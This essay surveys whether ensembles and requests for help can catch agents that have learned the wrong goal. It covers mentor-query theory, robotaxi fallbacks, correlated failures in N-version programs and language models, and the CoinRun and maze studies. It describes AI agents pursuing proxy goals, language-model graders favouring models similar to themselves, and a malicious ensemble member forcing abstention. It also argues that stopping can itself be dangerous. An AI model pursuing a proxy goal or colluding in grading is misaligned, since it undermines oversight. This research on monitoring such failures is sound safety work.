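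These results don't test whether ensembles help, because none of the main families of methods compares several policies. The new tasks also mostly changed the difficulty or appearance of a task, not its goal. The experts were programs, which don't get tired, and every request for help carried the same penalty.

### Asking for help when mistakes are permanent

Most theory about learning agents assumes that an agent can recover from its errors or start again. If it can't, trial and error is hopeless, because one untried action may lead to lasting success and another to lasting disaster, and the agent can't tell which is which. A mentor can solve this problem by showing the agent the right action. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study how many times the agent needs to ask.

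In this model, each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the product of these probabilities over all $T$ steps is the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout. The agent never observes the probabilities and learns only from the mentor's actions. Its regret is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout minus its own.

Their first theorem shows that, in general, if the number of questions grows more slowly than the number of steps, the worst-case regret approaches 1. To see why, suppose the input is a number between 0 and 1, and the range is split into 10,000 sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe. The other is harmless at the edges of the section but causes a catastrophe one time in 20,000 at its centre. Knowing which action is safe in one section reveals nothing about the other sections.

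An agent that faces a million random inputs and asks 1,000 questions gets information about at most a tenth of the sections. It has to guess in the rest, and about 450,000 of its actions will be wrong. Each wrong action has an average risk of failure of one in 40,000, so the agent has about one chance in 80,000 of finishing without failing, while the mentor would never have failed.

The positive theorem rules out such patchwork policies by assuming that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. It also assumes what Plaut and colleagues call local generalization, meaning that what the mentor did in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. If $\mu(x, a)$ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe with action $a$ in situation $x$, and $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy, then for some constant $L$

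$$\big|\mu(x, \pi^m(x)) - \mu(x, \pi^m(x'))\big| \;\le\; L\,\|x - x'\|$$

The algorithm keeps a weight for each candidate policy, asks the mentor at random moments, and lowers the weight of candidates that would have acted differently from the mentor, which limits the number of mistakes. Before acting, it also checks whether it has seen the mentor take the proposed action in a similar situation. If it hasn't, it asks the mentor, which limits the harm any one mistake can do. As $T$ grows, the total regret and the share of steps on which it asks both go to zero.

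The agent never sees $\mu$, so the same behaviour satisfies the bound for every $\mu$ that obeys local generalization. It also needs only distances between situations, while the Bayesian imitator has to compare explicit models.

A sequel by Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extends the result from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward. It compares the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point, so an agent that traps itself early on can't excuse its later results. The lost reward and the number of questions both grow at roughly the rate

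$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}$$

where $n$ is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Ignoring constants, an agent that takes a million steps would ask at about 3% of them if $n$ is 1, at 53% if $n$ is 10, and at 93% if $n$ is 100. The authors call the bound only barely sublinear for large $n$ and say that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. Starting from recorded demonstrations could reduce the number of questions considerably.

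The assumption about distances matters most for wrong goals. Moving the coin in CoinRun changes only a few pixels, so if the agent measures distance in pixels, the new level looks familiar and it may not ask for help. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because its assumption of local generalization fails when the distance puts "coin at the wall" close to "coin behind you". A suitable distance would keep those situations apart, but it would already have to reflect that the coin matters. According to the sequel, its method needs the equivalent of a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, and building one is a major open problem.

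### When stopping is the dangerous choice

All these guarantees treat abstaining or asking as harmless. But when the controller of a physical system gives no output, something else usually determines what happens. If a plant controller stops sending commands, the valves stay where they are and the pressure may keep rising. Stopping a car in a fast lane is also an action, and it may be worse than the uncertain action it replaced.

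A vehicle that has stopped safely may not stay safe. Popa (2026) reports in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* that driverless cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco during the holiday. A fallback is therefore itself a small policy, and it has to work in the unfamiliar situations that trigger it.

A power cut in the same city in December 2025 showed that help can be delayed when many systems ask for it at once. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, told Fortune (2025) that these cars generally stop and ask for remote help when they are unsure. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person to confirm. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but a spike in requests created a backlog, and the delayed answers added to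 the congestion. Koopman considered this an operational failure by the company and saw no apparent fault in the cars' software.

Suppose 1,000 cars share a team that can answer ten requests a minute. If each car asks once every five hours, the team receives about three requests a minute and keeps up easily. If all the cars ask at once, a backlog forms and the last car waits 100 minutes. The cost $c$ in the rule for when to ask therefore rises with the number of other cars asking, which a car deciding on its own doesn't know.

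Stopped cars can also block one another. A commentary from Stanford CIS, a centre for technology law, noted that this had happened with some robotaxis, and that clearing them might require moving particular cars first. Moving them in the right order may be difficult if remote assistance handles each car separately.

Waymo told its fleet to pull over and park, then returned the cars to their depots in waves. Smart Cities Dive reports that a software update will let them cross dark junctions "more decisively", so part of the remedy for too many requests was to have the cars send fewer. That is sensible for power cuts, now that engineers know what to expect, but it doesn't prepare the fleet for a different emergency. Koopman argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should demand proof that the cars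 can handle an earthquake.

The expert may also be wrong. A policy refers its hardest cases, so an expert's overall record can be misleading. Suppose an expert errs in 2% of all cases but in 35% of those the policy refers, where the policy alone would have erred in 30%. Deferring then increases errors, even if asking has no other drawback. Plaut, Zhu and Russell promise performance close to the mentor's, which helps little if the mentor is unsafe. They suggest that it may be better to avoid applications that lack a mentor who is nearly always safe.

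A system can learn when help is useful instead of asking whenever it is uncertain. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) trained a robot's request policy on records of whether past interventions had helped and how well the robot progressed alone. In simulation and a study with human operators, the policy reduced unnecessary alerts and gave novices more support without making experts less effective. But the approach needs a measure of progress, which brings back part of the objective that action-level caution tries to do without. A robot with the wrong goal might also seem to be progressing well, depending on that measure.

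Vanessa Kosoy proposed the voting rule in the discussion of michaelcohen's forum post, and noted that it assumes replacing a safe action with a question is always safe. Kosoy said this assumption "can and should be questioned". In reply, Paul Christiano listed as an open problem whether all the aligned systems might block at the same time. Caution about each action doesn't prevent this, because every system may have a good reason to stop.

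An attacker could exploit the same weakness. Kalai and colleagues note that with $s = 1$ a single malicious model can force their algorithm to abstain by giving zero probability to everything the other models would produce. Where stopping is safe, abstaining only makes the system useless. In a moving car or a chemical plant, the malicious model could cause an accident without getting a harmful action accepted.

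## Why separately trained models may make the same mistake

Even when the training data fit more than one goal, an ensemble can warn of a wrong goal only if separate training runs learn different ones. In an example from *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, developers train an AI to answer questions about weather reports, which give temperature, rainfall and wind but not sunshine. An honest agent answers with its best guess, while another agent gives whatever answer the developers would mark as correct. The two behave identically on every question the developers can check, so even perfect feedback can't guarantee that training produces the honest one. But every training run could still produce the same agent, whether the honest one or the other.

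Let $q$ be the probability that a single run learns the wrong goal. If $K$ runs are independent, all of them learn it with probability $q^K$:

| Chance that one run learns the wrong goal | All 5 members wrong | All 20 members wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | about 1 in a million |
| 80% | 33% | 1% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% |

When all members of an ensemble make the same error, there is no disagreement to reveal it. The designer also trains only one ensemble, so an error in what its members learned can persist across inputs. An ensemble that misreads one photograph may read the next one correctly, but if all five members have learned to run to the wall, they will all do so in level after level.

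It is fair to assume that runs differing only in their random seeds are independent, because $q$ already reflects everything the members share, such as the data, the architecture and the training method. But nobody knows $q$. Suppose a designer thinks it equally likely that the training set-up favours the proxy goal ($q = 0.95$) or the intended one ($q = 0.05$). Using the average, 0.5, gives a 3% risk of a unanimous mistake. The actual risk is about 39%, because it is 77% in the first case and close to zero in the second.

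The members are as likely to be unanimously right as unanimously wrong, so when all five agree, the chance that they have the intended goal is still only 50%. Their agreement is evidence that the set-up strongly favours one goal, but it doesn't show which one. If each member had a known and independent 20% chance of being wrong, agreement between all five would reduce the chance of a mistake to about 0.1%.

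### Some inputs are harder than others

Software engineers studied a similar problem in the 1980s. In N-version programming, several people or teams each write a program from the same specification, and the system uses the answer that most of the programs give. Engineers hoped that programs written separately would have different mistakes.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why they might not. Let $\theta(x)$ be the proportion of all possible programmers whose program would fail on input $x$. If two programmers work independently, both of their programs fail on that input with probability $\theta(x)^2$. Averaging over inputs gives

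$$\Pr(\text{both fail}) = \mathbb{E}[\theta^2] = \big(\mathbb{E}[\theta]\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

If two programs failed independently, the chance of both failing on the same input would be the square of the average failure rate. The actual chance is higher by the variance in failure rate across inputs, which disappears only if practically every input has the same failure rate. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* describes this as variation in the "difficulty" of the inputs. Programmers' failures can therefore coincide even if they never talk to each other or share a textbook.

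Suppose half the inputs have a failure rate of 0 and half have a rate of 0.2. Each program fails on 10% of inputs, so independence predicts that two programs fail together on 1%. They fail together on 4% of the inputs in the second half, or 2% of all inputs. The discrepancy grows with the number of programs, and five programs fail together 16 times as often as independence predicts.

Voting can increase the error rate on the hardest inputs. If 60% of programmers would get an input wrong, a majority of three programs is wrong about 65% of the time and a majority of five about 68% of the time. Similarly, if training strongly favours a proxy goal, voting across an ensemble can make the wrong action more likely wherever the proxy and intended goals lead to different actions.

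### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They asked 27 students at two American universities to each write the same Pascal program, which had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They told the students not to discuss the work with each other and required each program to pass 200 random tests before entering the experiment. They then ran all the programs on a million more tests and compared their output with that of a carefully checked reference program.

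Of the 27 programs, 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests, and six of those never failed. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If the programs had failed independently, this would have happened on about 127 tests, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Eight programs failed together on two of the tests.

Writing the programs at different universities did little to prevent shared failures. One program from Virginia failed 323 tests, and one from California failed all of those too. If they had failed independently, they would probably have had no failures in common, since the expected number is 0.3.

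About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs. One task was to check whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can check this by measuring the angle at one of the points, which is 0 or 180 degrees if the points are in line. More than one of the students who wrote the programs forgot the 180-degree case. Knight and Leveson blamed this mistake on a poor understanding of geometry, and they didn't think the specification was at fault for the shared mistakes. The students had also given surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts of the problem were hardest.

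They offer another possible explanation that carries over well to machine learning. Testing may remove unusual mistakes and leave the common ones, because common mistakes tend to concern subtle points that tests miss. Similarly, training removes goals that earn poor reward on the training levels and leaves the proxies that those levels can't distinguish from the intended goal.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems in place of the students. Five coding tools, 23 language models and three programming languages were combined to produce 69 programs, of which 48 passed the 200 tests. On a million further tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times, when about 115 would be expected if their failures were independent. Many programs made the same geometry mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle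 of a given size, they calculated the circle that passes through all three. That circle is enormous when the points are almost in a line, even though a small one would cover them.

Programs often failed on the same tests even when they were written in different programming languages or with different coding tools. Among pairs of programs in different languages that both failed at least once, 81 of 146 failed on exactly the same tests. Voting still reduced the average number of failures from 387 for single programs to 131 for teams of three, and 68% of the teams never failed.

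Ron and colleagues' counts are consistent with about 18 of the 48 programs sharing a mistake that shows up on the same 419 tests. If so, 31% of all possible teams of three would include at least two of those 18 programs, enough to outvote a correct program. All three members would share the mistake in only about 5% of teams. A system that abstained unless all three agreed would therefore catch the mistake far more often than a majority vote would. This works because most of the programs got those tests right. If 46 of the 48 had made the mistake, all three members would share it in 88% of teams.

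### Runs that differ only in their seeds

Neural networks trained on the same data can also end up with different rules. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training process underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data similar to the training data (*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, 2020). They found that such models could behave very differently on other kinds of data, in applications from medical imaging to language, even when only their random seeds differed.

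The clearest example is from *BERTs of a Feather Do Not Generalize Together* (2019), in which McCoy, Min and Linzen trained BERT, a language model, 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Every run used the same pretrained model and the same data. Only the starting weights of the final layer and the order of the examples differed. On ordinary test sentences, all 100 runs had an accuracy between 83.6% and 84.8%.

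McCoy and colleagues then gave the models sentence pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor". The second doesn't follow from the first, but a model that relies on shared words will answer that it does. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66% across runs, so the members of an ensemble drawn from them would have a reasonable chance of disagreeing. Training with different seeds can therefore sometimes produce the disagreement that ensemble methods need, although even the best run was wrong about a third of the time.

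More recently, in *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection*, Anumasa, Shah and colleagues (2026) separately trained five networks to recognize types of land in satellite images. On the usual entropy measure, the networks' disagreement was 0.023 on clear images, 0.263 on moderately blurred ones and 0.288 on strongly blurred ones. Under both levels of blur, disagreement made up more than a third of the ensemble's total uncertainty.

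But blur removes details that the networks need, while moving a coin leaves both the coin and the wall clear. Rotating the satellite images by 90 degrees made them unfamiliar without hiding anything, and it raised the ensemble's total uncertainty only from 0.076 to 0.104. Confidence was appropriate because a rotated image of a forest still shows a forest. The experiment is therefore good evidence that networks disagree when information is missing, but not that they disagree when two clear features point to different answers.

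### Different weights, same behaviour

When two features both predict the right answer, networks may nearly always rely on the simpler one. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) joined pictures of handwritten digits to photographs of vehicles, so that either half was enough to identify the image's class. The networks learned to use the digit. When they were then tested with randomly chosen digits, their accuracy fell to about the level of guessing, even though the photographs were still enough to identify the class. Ensembles could fail in the same way, because separately trained members relied on the same simple feature. The situation in CoinRun is similar, with the wall as the simple feature.

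The members of an ensemble can agree even when their weights are quite different. In *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026) studied graph neural networks, which take data made of linked points, such as molecules or road maps, and make each prediction by combining information from neighbouring points. They trained ensembles of five networks on eight datasets and compared each ensemble with a single network.

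In image recognition, ensembles typically give the correct answers about 20% more probability than a single network does. On graph datasets, the gain was below 1% for classification and typically about 5% for predicting a number. Most of that 5% came from averaging out random errors, and the estimates of uncertainty improved little. Ensembles of ten gave almost the same results. When the researchers tested the networks on data unlike the training data, errors increased but the gain stayed below 3%.

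On one traffic-speed dataset, the ensemble was very confident far from any measured road. Its predicted probabilities scored 2.39, where lower is better. A single network scored 2.51, and a trivial method that made the same prediction everywhere scored 1.37. A Gaussian process designed for such maps scored 0.98, so the data allowed much better estimates of uncertainty.

Vieira and colleagues call this epistemic collapse. They averaged the weights of several members into one network to check whether the members had arrived at the same weights. The averaged network generally did worse than a single member, which suggests that the members had different weights but computed nearly the same function. Earlier work had reported epistemic collapse mainly in very large models or ensembles.

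They explain the agreement partly by how these networks combine information. Every member fits the known labels, so the members agree at the labelled points. If predictions also change little from one point to the next, the members can't move far apart in between. When the members fit the labels exactly, the total variance among their predictions has the bound

$$\sum_v \mathrm{Var}\big(f(v)\big) \;\le\; \frac{\rho - \mathcal{E}_{\min}}{\lambda_U}$$

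Here $\rho$ limits how much predictions vary between neighbours, on average over training runs. $\mathcal{E}_{\min}$ is the smallest variation possible for predictions that fit the labels, and $\lambda_U$ is larger when the unlabelled points are better connected to labelled ones. For a road with a label at each end and nine unlabelled junctions in between, $\lambda_U$ is about 0.098. If $\rho$ exceeds $\mathcal{E}_{\min}$ by 0.1, the total variance over the nine junctions is at most about 1. With 99 unlabelled junctions and the same excess, this bound is about 100 times higher.

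The bound covers networks with a particular bias toward smooth predictions, but the same reasoning should apply more widely. If the training data determine some of the predictions and a shared bias determines most of the rest, models trained from different seeds can disagree on only the few that remain.

Designers can also remove disagreement when they try to save money. A common shortcut is to train one large network, freeze it, and attach several small output networks, called heads, that make separate predictions. In the satellite experiment, adding five heads increased the number of weights by only about 4%. But Anumasa and colleagues warn that heads trained with the same features, labels and objective can converge on nearly the same predictions. The heads also can't disagree about anything the frozen network doesn't represent. If its features didn't record the coin's position, for example,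 no head could learn to go to the coin.

### Language models from different companies

To compare how often two models fail together, researchers first have to allow for their accuracy. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions by chance and both be wrong on 1%. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, measured the excess with a quantity they call error consistency:

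$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of questions on which the two models are both right or both wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected by chance. If the observed share for these two models is 94%, then $\kappa = (0.94 - 0.82)/0.18 \approx 0.67$, and they are both wrong on 7% of questions instead of the 1% expected by chance. Geirhos and colleagues found that image networks with quite different architectures made very similar errors, while the errors of networks and humans overlapped little more than expected by chance.

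*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) adapted the measure to language models, also counting whether two models give the same wrong answer and how much probability they put on it. It found that the mistakes of leading models become more similar as the models become more capable. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern among more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models made similar errors even when they had neither in common.

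Eckhardt and Lee would predict part of this similarity for any group of models. These measures calculate the chance level from each model's average accuracy, as if all questions were equally hard. Since some questions are harder than others, even models with nothing in common would score above zero. It isn't clear how much of the rise in similarity with capability this explains.

The similarity also matters for deferral, because the more trusted system may be a language model, and one that shares the policy's misconceptions will tend to approve its mistakes. Goel and colleagues asked nine models to grade other models' written answers without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67% of a Llama model's,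 although the Llama model was more accurate.

Knowing that two models come from different companies or word their answers differently may therefore be a poor guide to whether they will fail separately. Tieman and Markou (2026) looked for a better guide in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. They collected 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended prompts from 38 models. For each of the 703 pairs of models, they estimated how many text patterns the answers share by measuring how much shorter a compression program could make two answers by storing them together. They then compared the result with scrambled versions of the same answers to remove the part that depends only on how often each character appears.

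The models also answered questions from ten unrelated tests. Pairs that were further apart by this measure gave the same wrong answer less often, even after the researchers controlled for the models' ability and for similarity of meaning. The rank correlation between distance and shared failure averaged −0.216 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122) and was negative on all ten tests. On a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance, shared failure averaged 0.167 among the closest pairs and 0.086 among the furthest apart. Similarity of meaning alone was almost no use for predicting shared failure.

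This could help a designer choose members for an ensemble, but the effect is modest. Even the most distant pairs shared more failures than expected by chance. Tieman and Markou did not test whether an ensemble of distant models performs better. The correlation also doesn't establish that different ways of writing cause separate failures.

Repeated answers from one model are the extreme case, because they share everything except the random choice of words. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, asked an 8-billion-parameter model each medical question eight times. On one set of exam questions, all eight answers agreed for 746 questions, and the unanimous answer was wrong for 100 of them (13.4%). On a much harder set, 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong. Right and wrong unanimous answers had the same agreement score, so no threshold on that score could separate them.

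Wang and colleagues had more success by challenging the model with documents that supported other answers. With a neutral instruction on the first set, 12.0% of the wrong unanimous answers changed, compared with 3.6% of the right ones. Most wrong answers still did not change, and because right answers were far more common to begin with, about two-thirds of the answers that changed had been right.

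### What makes runs agree

Shared data contribute to shared errors, but their effect is easy to overstate. Li, Sarna and Lin (2025), in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, trained several kinds of model on the same California house prices, and every pair had positively correlated errors. Some of this correlation would occur even if the models had nothing in common. For example, if a house sells for far more than its description suggests, every reasonable model will underestimate its price.

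Li, Sarna and Lin's comparisons between kinds of model are more informative. On a set of ordinary photographs, two convolutional networks made strongly correlated errors, but their errors were only weakly correlated with those of other kinds of model. Correlations were more widespread among the language models they trained on the same financial news, which they attribute to the models' similar architectures. Giving each model slightly different information helped less than using different kinds of model. When they trained eight models of one kind on the house prices, leaving out a different input each time, the errors were still moderately to strongly correlated.

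Shared pretraining doesn't always produce agreement either. All 100 BERT models started from the same pretrained network and still learned different ways of treating swapped words. Agreement probably depends more on how strongly everything the runs share favours one of the available rules. That bias was so strong with the digits and photographs that a new seed made little difference, but it was apparently weaker with the swapped words, so small random effects could change the outcome.

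If training strongly favours one goal, training more members the same way is an inefficient remedy. With $q = 0.95$, two members have different goals only 9.5% of the time. If the designer could find a second training set-up that favoured the intended goal just as strongly, one member from each would differ 90.5% of the time. Changing the data or the architecture might achieve this, but nobody can be sure without knowing which goals each set-up favours. Other methods train the members to differ from one another.

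Most of this evidence concerns wrong answers rather than wrong goals. The interceptor programs, the medical questions and the traffic speeds all have correct answers, and the failures come from ignorance, carelessness or the difficulty of the task. A more capable model should make fewer of these mistakes, but goal misgeneralization may not decline in the same way, because a highly capable policy can still pursue a proxy instead of the intended goal.

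The experiments with swapped words and with digits are more relevant, because in both, two rules fit the training data and researchers could see which one each network had learned. Their results conflict, however, and neither experiment involves an agent that acts over many steps. To estimate $q$ for such an agent, researchers would have to repeat the same training with many seeds, test the resulting agents in situations where the two goals lead to different actions, and count how many agents pursue each goal.

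## Tests on agents that have learned the wrong goal

In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) repeated the same training hundreds of times in one small maze and counted which goal each agent learned. They started from an experiment in which Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line and found that it usually chose a yellow gem over a red line. The software in that experiment shrank each image before the agent received it. In a sample of 100 levels, this erased the line about half the time and the gem about a fifth of the time. The agent may often have gone to the gem because the gem was the only object it could see.

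Ramanauskas and Şimşek built a simpler maze without this problem, which also cut a training run from about 40 hours of computing to 40 minutes. They trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, varying only the random seed, which determined the starting weights and the training levels. They tested each agent on the same 1,000 levels with two new objects. Most agents stayed competent. A trained agent typically reached an object in about 4 steps, compared with 96 for an agent moving at random. They also trained more groups of 100 agents with plain black backgrounds, or with a red line as the goal.

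| Training goal | Choice in the test | What the 100 agents did |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow line, textured background | Red line or yellow gem | Most strongly preferred the gem, and several had no preference |
| Yellow line, textured background | Green line or yellow gem | Many preferred the line and others the gem |
| Yellow line, black background | Red line or green line | Roughly even split, with many showing no strong preference |
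| Red line, black background | Yellow line or red gem | Roughly even split |

The way computers store colour explains much of this. An image has separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow is red plus green, so an agent can find a yellow line through either the red or the green channel. An agent that relies on the green channel will also be drawn to a green line. Which channel an agent comes to rely on seems arbitrary. Agents' choices between red and green lines accounted for 56% of the variation in how strongly they preferred the yellow gem to the red line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek could not explain the even split in the last row.

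These results are encouraging for ensembles because they show that identical training can produce competent agents with different goals. But whether an ensemble gives a warning depends on which objects the agents encounter. Suppose the designers wanted agents that go to lines. If half of all trained agents would choose a green line and half a yellow gem, five randomly chosen agents would all make the same choice only about 6% of the time. If the same five agents had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, most or all of them would probably go to the gem, and there would be little disagreement to reveal the mistake.

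Even if each agent splits its choices evenly between the two objects, the agents may not disagree with one another. An agent with no preference may go to whichever object is nearer. Five such agents would agree on every level and still choose the wrong object about half the time.

An ensemble may also miss a goal that few training runs learn. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line and found only one that strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. If the goal the designers wanted were equally rare, an ensemble of five agents would have about a 1% chance of including one that had learned it.

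Using a different kind of policy doesn't guarantee a different goal. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes a grid world where the goal was always in the top right corner during training. A decision tree policy trained there learned the wrong goal, which people could see by reading the tree. Policies that people can't read showed the same behaviour.

### What consistent preferences imply for an ensemble

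Brown and Young trained each maze agent with only one seed, but they argue that symmetries among the many training histories serve a similar purpose to using more seeds. Their results also indirectly bound how much repeated runs could differ.

Of their 108 main agents, 12 trained on a single object, one for each combination of three colours and four shapes. The other 96 began as copies of those 12 and then trained on a second object. Brown and Young tested every agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, in 100 mazes per pair. Some of the objects had a colour or shape that no agent had trained on. For each agent, they gave every object a score $s$ and assumed that

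$$\Pr(\text{A before B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the agent should reach A first about 73% of the time. The scores were about 90% accurate on held-out pairs, but that figure excludes near-ties and covers a larger set of 298 agents, some of which trained with a distracting object in the maze. Training did not require such consistency, since each agent had only ever earned reward for one object at a time.

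They then tried to predict these preferences from the training history alone. Their model describes an object by its colour and shape, and it uses one matrix $M$ of similarities between features for all the agents. If an agent starts with no preferences and trains only on goal $g$, the model's value for another object $x$, as a share of the goal's value, is

$$\frac{v(x)}{v(g)} = \frac{x^\top M g}{g^\top M g}$$

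Under the fitted matrix, an agent trained on a red cross values a blue cross about 63% as much as the red cross, and a red ring about 25% as much. All five agents in an ensemble trained on red crosses would therefore probably prefer the blue cross to the red ring, which would be the wrong choice if the designers had wanted red objects.

The agents generally preferred shape to colour, with exceptions such as an agent trained on a red diamond, which strongly preferred red objects to diamonds. Crosses had the strongest effect and black, which was also the colour of the walls, had the weakest. In Ramanauskas and Şimşek's maze, by contrast, colour explained much of what the agents did. The two experiments used different networks and image sizes, so a bias that agents share in one set-up may not appear in another.

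The model's accuracy limits how much the seed could have mattered. From training history alone, the model identified the preferred object in 79% of pairs, excluding near-ties and episodes in which an agent reached neither object. It could not have done so well if a new seed often reversed the preference. Roughly, two runs with the same history would prefer different objects in at most a third of pairs ($2 \times 0.79 \times 0.21 \approx 0.33$), and five runs would all prefer the same object in at least 31% ($0.79^5 \approx 0.31$). The real rate of agreement is probably higher, because some of the model's errors must come from its own simplifications.

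An agent trained first on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly favoured blue objects and diamonds, which suggests that early preferences can persist through later training. If designers start every member of an ensemble from the same pretrained network, all the members could inherit an unwanted goal from it.

### Averages don't show whether runs disagree

Other papers on goal misgeneralization give less detail about individual runs. Langosco and colleagues report that the behaviour was consistent across seeds but give no figures for individual seeds. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) reports averages over several seeds with standard errors, and maps where in a maze an agent can find the cheese, but only for the first of eight seeds.

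You can't tell from agents' average score whether an ensemble of them would disagree. Suppose the average agent finds the cheese in half of the levels. If half of the runs always find it and the others never do, an ensemble of five would usually contain both kinds of agent. But every run might instead find it in the same half of the levels, and then the members would agree everywhere, including on their mistakes.

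Abdel Sadek and colleagues study a method meant to prevent agents from learning the wrong goal. It concentrates training on levels with high regret, which is the gap between the agent's reward and the best possible reward. An agent that always runs to the corner has high regret on levels where the cheese is somewhere else, so training comes to include more of those levels. With ordinary training on a fixed mix of levels, agents in two of the three environments kept learning the wrong goal until about 10% of the levels distinguished it from the intended one. The regret-based methods usually needed far fewer such levels, but they still need some, or a way to generate them. For designers who have neither, Abdel Sadek and colleagues point to work on asking for help.

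### Asking for help after passing the coin

In a CoinRun experiment, Trinh and colleagues tested whether a warning comes in time. They trained a weak agent on the original levels and an expert agent on levels with the coin in random places, then ran the weak agent on 1,000 levels of the second kind. Whenever the weak agent asked for help, the expert chose its next move, and the weak agent then took over again. A run scored 10 if the agent reached the coin and 0 otherwise. Asking for help didn't reduce the score, but the researchers compared methods at equal request rates.

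Their first five methods used the weak agent's own output. The agent asked for help when any one of these signals crossed a threshold:

- the probability of its most likely action was low
- the raw score of its highest-scoring action was low, before the network converted scores to probabilities
- the probability of the action it had actually drawn was low
- the raw score of that action was low
- the entropy of its action probabilities was high

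The researchers set the thresholds on the original levels. With one threshold, for example, the agent asked whenever its highest probability was below the 20th percentile of the values recorded there. On the new levels, it asked on very nearly 20% of steps, and other percentiles matched similarly closely. This is a bad sign, because the agent would have asked more often if moving the coin had made it noticeably less certain overall.

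All five methods beat the weak agent playing alone, even when it rarely asked for help, and they did not differ significantly from one another. But most requests came at the far wall, and the agent rarely asked when it met the coin in the middle of a level. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent may have noticed at the wall that the level was not ending as usual. A simpler explanation is that the agent was uncertain because it had almost no experience of standing at the wall, since training levels ended as soon as it reached the coin. That uncertainty need not have anything to do with the coin.

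Late requests were probably even less useful because each gave the agent only one expert move. An agent at the wall has to travel all the way back to the coin, and the weak agent tends to run right again whenever it regains control. Trinh and colleagues suggest longer periods of help as future work.

They next tried to detect unfamiliar observations directly. Their detector, Deep-SVDD, learns to enclose familiar observations in the smallest possible sphere and uses distance from the centre to measure how unfamiliar an observation is. One version used the raw image, and the other used features from the second-to-last layer of the weak agent's network. The version with these features clearly beat the five action-based methods, while the raw-image version beat them only slightly. A coin covers very few pixels, so moving it hardly changes the image.

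Random requests were as good as either detector and significantly better than all five action-based signals. (YRC-Bench later produced similar results in several environments.) The researchers suspect that random requests help because they are spread over the whole level, so the expert can steer the agent before it passes the coin. The detector that uses internal features also triggered requests throughout the level. The researchers found no correlation between these requests and the appearance of the coin, so the detector's good score doesn't show that it detected the problem.

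### Whether the agent represented the coin

Trinh and colleagues trained two request policies on the test levels, much like the oracle in YRC-Bench, to find out how much better a request policy could be. Both did far better than every other method, and even better than the expert alone.

One policy used the game image, and the other used only the weak agent's internal features. The table shows how often each asked for help.

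| What the request policy used | Coin present | Coin absent |
|---|---|---|
| Game image | 11.4% | 0% |
| Weak agent's features | 6.1% | 13.4% |

The policy with the image had learned to call the expert when the coin appeared. The policy with the weak agent's features called the expert near ledges, wherever the coin was. Many coins in its training levels were on ledges, so this was a good strategy for a policy with no information about coins.

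Trinh and colleagues conclude that the weak agent's features don't represent the coin at all, since the agent had earned full reward by reaching the right-hand end. The evidence is indirect, though, because a policy can fail to use information it has. A more direct test would train a small network to read the coin's position from the features. Langosco and colleagues also found that their agent missed the coin slightly less often than a policy that couldn't see it would, which is hard to reconcile with the conclusion. The features may represent the coin, but too weakly to guide requests.

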